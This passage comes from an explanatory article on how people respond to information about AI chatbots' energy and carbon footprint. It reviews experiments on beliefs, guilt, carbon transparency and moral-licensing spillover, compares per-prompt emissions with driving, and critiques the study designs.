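The texts changed beliefs much more than plans. Bad news lowered expected chatbot use by 9.3 points on a 200-point scale, and it didn't make people significantly less likely to buy a subscription. Brodeur and colleagues surveyed everyone right after the reading and never checked what they did later.

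The two texts also covered different topics. The bad news was about chatbots and named ChatGPT, while the good news was about heating and cooling buildings. That may be why only the bad news affected expected chatbot use. Even so, people who read that AI can save energy in buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people treat "AI" as one category, so a company could improve its chatbot's image by talking about smart thermostats.

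The bad-news text also relied on an extreme scenario, in which every Google search uses AI. Its figure of 29.2 TWh a year, about as much as Ireland uses, comes from the same 2023 article by de Vries as the 2.9 Wh estimate. That would be two-thirds of all the electricity Google used in 2025. Reading either text made people rate their knowledge of the subject about four to five points lower than the group that read nothing.

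Studies of real conservation programmes suggest that information alone may do little to change behaviour. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of more than 430 studies, in which such programmes raised environmentally friendly behaviour by 2 to 12 percentage points. Money and comparisons with other people worked best, and education and feedback worked least well.

Feelings may explain part of people's response to these messages. *The Dilemma of Carbon‐Conscious Consumers*, in the journal *Psychology and Marketing*, combines an exploratory study of how consumers react to carbon information about AI services, an experiment, and a third study that recorded facial expressions and skin conductance. People judged how responsible the brand was, and they felt guilt or pride. The article recommends that companies be transparent about carbon to build trust. But a company could gain that trust by publishing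 its emissions without lowering them, and customers who think better of the brand may use its chatbot more.

Guilt doesn't reliably lead to action either. NIM's *Can information about carbon footprints backfire*, which covers consumer choices in general, reports that people often feel bad when they see their own footprint, but that the information helps only if they also get suitable reference values. For a chatbot, a useful reference would be a car journey or a hot shower. A day of short questions looks tiny next to either, so an accurate comparison might do more to reassure people than to reduce their use.

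### From one green choice to the next

Someone who picks an efficient model might behave differently in the rest of their life, an effect that psychologists call spillover. It can go in either direction:

- **Moral licensing:** after a good deed, people feel they have earned the right to behave less well. Someone who has used the "eco" chatbot all week might feel better about driving to the shops.
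- **Moral cleansing:** after doing something they regret, people try to make up for it. Someone who feels guilty about their ChatGPT use might eat less meat that week.
- **Consistency:** people who see themselves act in a green way may start to think of themselves as green, and carry on.

With chatbots, spillover into other behaviour could easily matter more than the direct effect. At the rates Patkar and colleagues use, a short exchange takes about 0.29 Wh with GPT-4o and 0.05 Wh with GPT-4o mini, so choosing the smaller model saves about 0.08 g of carbon at the US average. Driving an extra 100 metres in a petrol car emits about 28 g, which would cancel the savings from about 340 prompts. A user who felt guilty and walked one kilometre instead of driving would save about as much carbon as 1,000 prompts emit.

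Licensing within chatbot use is less of a worry, because a person who switched from GPT-4o to the smaller model would have to send more than five times as many prompts to cancel the saving.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* cites research in which electric car buyers were more likely to save energy in other ways, but also research in which some owners felt less guilty about driving and so might drive more. It also cites a British study in which people who were careful about the environment at home were the most likely to choose the most polluting transport for their holidays. The British result could have a simpler explanation, such as greener people having more money to travel.

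*Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation* (2025) describes a 2013 experiment in which residents received weekly feedback on their water use. They used less water but more energy, which the paper calls suggestive evidence of moral licensing. Another explanation is that people who concentrate on one goal may neglect others. In a 2023 experiment by Trachtman, reminders to log meals made people less likely to complete their meditation sessions, and reminders to meditate made them less likely to log meals. Licensing can't easily explain that result, because logging a meal doesn't earn moral credit.

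Klesel and Messer ran the one direct test of licensing with AI models. They predicted that people who chose the efficient, B-rated model would send more or longer prompts. Among the 173 people who saw the label, those who chose that model sent a median of 4.5 prompts and the others sent 4. The median number of tokens per prompt was almost identical, at 1,220 and 1,229. Neither difference was significant.

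This is weak evidence against licensing. With groups of 68 and 105 people, the test could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.44 standard deviations or more, about twice the size of a small effect. Participants also had little room to overuse the chatbot in a ten-minute paid task. And as with the satisfaction scores, participants chose their own models, so the efficient group could have included more people who use AI sparingly, which would have hidden a licensing effect. Comparing everyone who saw the label with everyone who didn't would have avoided this problem, because the researchers assigned the label at random.

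The test also covered only what people did with the chatbot in that session. The nine students who used the ChatGPT panel answered one general question about how much they cared for the environment, before and after using it. None of these researchers recorded whether people drove, flew, ate or heated their homes differently after seeing AI's footprint.
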